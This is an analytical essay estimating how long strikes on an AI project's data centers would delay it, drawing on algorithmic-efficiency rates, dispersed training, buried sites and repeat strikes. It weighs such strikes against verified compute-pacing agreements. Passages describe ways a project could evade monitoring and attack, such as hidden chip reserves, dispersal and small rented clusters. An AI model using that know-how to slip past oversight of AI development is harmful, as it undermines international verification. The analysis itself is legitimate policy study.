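Amazon's Gulf sites have recovered slowly from Iran's drone strikes, though few owners are richer or more experienced. On September 15, 2026, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon gave up on recovering data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also reports that damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment but gave no date, promising only an update "in the coming months".

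CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that backup zones within one region are no help when an attacker hits several of them. An AI developer that learned from this would keep its backup copies on another continent.

Amazon as a whole barely slowed down. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September statement. The Gulf sites may also be a poor guide to how fast an owner could rebuild. Amazon had little reason to rush new servers into a region that Iran was still threatening, while a government that believed its survival depended on AI would try harder to replace what it lost.

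### The basic calculation

An owner that replaced nothing would still recover, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the compute used in training, k is the benefit of using more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

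Suppose a strike destroys 90 percent of a project's compute. The remaining tenth can do the former work once algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 15 months.

The sixfold rate is uncertain because Ho and his colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply gains of about four, five and 20 times a year. At those rates, the delay would be between nine and 20 months. The researchers' full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, which gives a delay of 25 months.

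The owner needs fifteen months to get back to its former pace. It could finish one model sooner by accepting a longer training run, because recent models have needed surprisingly little compute. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's training record on December 4, 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could do 10^26 operations in about a month. If a strike left only 10,000 of them, the owner could still train such a model in less than ten months, even without better algorithms.

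The owner would need even less time if it had saved a partly trained model. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it through trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index of overall capability. Most of the gain must have come from the later stages. An owner with a surviving copy could skip the first stage, though reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute.

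### Changing the assumptions

The 15-month figure assumes that the owner buys no chips, which would require a perfect embargo. If the project's remaining compute instead grew 2.5 times a year, as quarterly chip sales do, it would recover in ten months. The embargo would therefore add about five months, or more if the owner could otherwise replace all the lost chips at once.

Hidden reserves would shorten the delay. If the owner had secretly kept chips equal to another tenth of its original compute, a fifth would survive the strike, and the owner would need 11 months. The day after Anthropic's disclosure, a commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that it was bad for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones might have used more, and that the most dangerous abilities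 might need more too. Both of the reply's points are fair, but the disclosure still makes a small hidden cluster more worrying than before.

The assumption that matters most is how fast research continues after the strike. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan himself thinks it may still be the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

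(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With a tenth of the compute and the same labor, the project's research would run at 0.1^0.45, or 35 percent, of its former speed. The project would then take about 3.6 years to become ten times as efficient. The delay could be longer, because AI models now do some of the research and would have fewer chips to run on.

| Assumption | Time until the project regains its former pace |
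|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute survives, efficiency improves sixfold a year | 15 months |
| Efficiency improves threefold a year | 25 months |
| The remaining compute also grows 2.5 times a year | 10 months |
| Hidden reserves double the surviving compute | 11 months |
| Research slows in line with the lost compute | 43 months |
| Research slows, but hidden reserves double the surviving compute | 22 months |

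The 43-month figure applies only to a project that has to discover everything itself. If foreign companies keep doing research and publish it, or if spies steal it, the project benefits from those companies' compute as well as its own. A state with good contacts abroad would probably recover in a year or two, and an isolated one could take much longer.

Recent progress has also been faster than the historical average. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main result, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If algorithms improved at double the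 old rate, the 15 months would shrink to less than eight. But a project that had just lost most of its chips couldn't keep up that pace alone. Tadepalli thinks more research compute, not help from AI, accounts for over half of the acceleration.

A smaller correction in the other direction might lengthen the delay. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. The surviving tenth of the cluster might therefore gain less from new research than the whole cluster would have. A tenfold difference in size is far less than the 100,000-fold difference in his example, so the extra delay would probably be modest.

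### Dispersed and buried sites

An owner who expected a strike could make it much harder to destroy 90 percent of its compute by spreading out its chips. Suppose the owner divides them equally among ten sites, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The attacker then has a 38 percent chance of destroying at least nine sites. On average a fifth of the compute would survive, and losing the other four-fifths would delay the owner by only 11 months.

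Developers used to keep the chips for one training run close together because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but this is becoming less necessary. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model, released in 2024, across several data centers. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately and compare results only occasionally. In their tests on small models, eight groups matched ordinary training while exchanging one five-hundredth as much data. Larger models are harder to train this way, and the links between sites add cables that a saboteur could cut. But an owner that could tolerate some loss of speed would no longer need to put all its chips at one enormous site that could be targeted.

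Burying the chips, as the Emirates are considering, is another way to protect them. In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bombs on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain. Few other air forces could have attempted the strike. A data center is harder to bury than an enrichment plant because it turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment on the surface as well as power lines. An attacker could stop the work by hitting those. The chips would survive, though, and the owner could restart them after repairs, so the strike might buy weeks or months instead of a year.

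Dispersing and hardening a project takes money and time, and having to move into a mountain before training can proceed safe from attack is itself a delay. A believable threat could slow a project in this limited way without an attack, though the coalition would later face a harder target.

### When one or two years would be worth having

A strike can delay one project by more than it delays the world. If the next most advanced project is three months behind and nobody stops it, a strike that sets the leader back 15 months postpones the danger by three months. A strike is most useful against a project that is well ahead of everyone except states that obey the limits.

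A delay is also worth little if nobody uses it to reduce the danger. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and a strike would postpone that outcome by a year without making it less likely. For eight billion people, the delay would add an expected 80 million years of life. A 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, would take away the same number. These figures are invented, but they show that postponing the danger would hardly justify attacking a nuclear power on its own.

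The case for a strike is much stronger if the year of delay makes the catastrophe less likely. For example, governments might be one round of talks away from an agreement on inspections, or chip-exporting countries might need a year to track their sales properly. Safety researchers might need time to fix a known fault in a particular kind of model. The case is weaker if the researchers only hope to make general progress, because the project's owner could lose interest in safety after an attack and work in secret, as Iraq did on its nuclear program after the 1981 strike.

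A coalition should also compare the strike with peaceful ways to gain the same time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, let auditors verify this, and shift most of the compute from improving AI to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to improve AI at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay AI's rapid self-improvement by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The plan would not work on an owner that refused to take part, but if other owners joined, it would delay many projects at once for about as long as a successful strike would, without a war.

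### Repeating the strike

If the coalition had no lasting arrangement ready when the delay ended, it would have to attack again. On the central estimate, that would be about 15 months after the first strike, or sooner if the owner was willing to run its remaining chips for longer.

Each new target would be harder to find. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s to finish in three months. With sixfold annual progress, about 3,200 would be enough for an equally capable model after 15 months, and 320 after two years and seven months. The first cluster needs around 45 megawatts of electricity, so power companies and people studying satellite images would notice it. The last needs less than half a megawatt, about as much as 400 American homes use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same point about inspections, which have to cover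 more and more compute to catch training at a fixed level of capability.

Slower research would lengthen this timetable, and a coalition that controlled both chip sales and the spread of new methods might go many years between strikes. Without such controls, the owner could eventually rent the 320 chips in a commercial data center with thousands of other customers, and the coalition would have to bomb those customers' servers as well.
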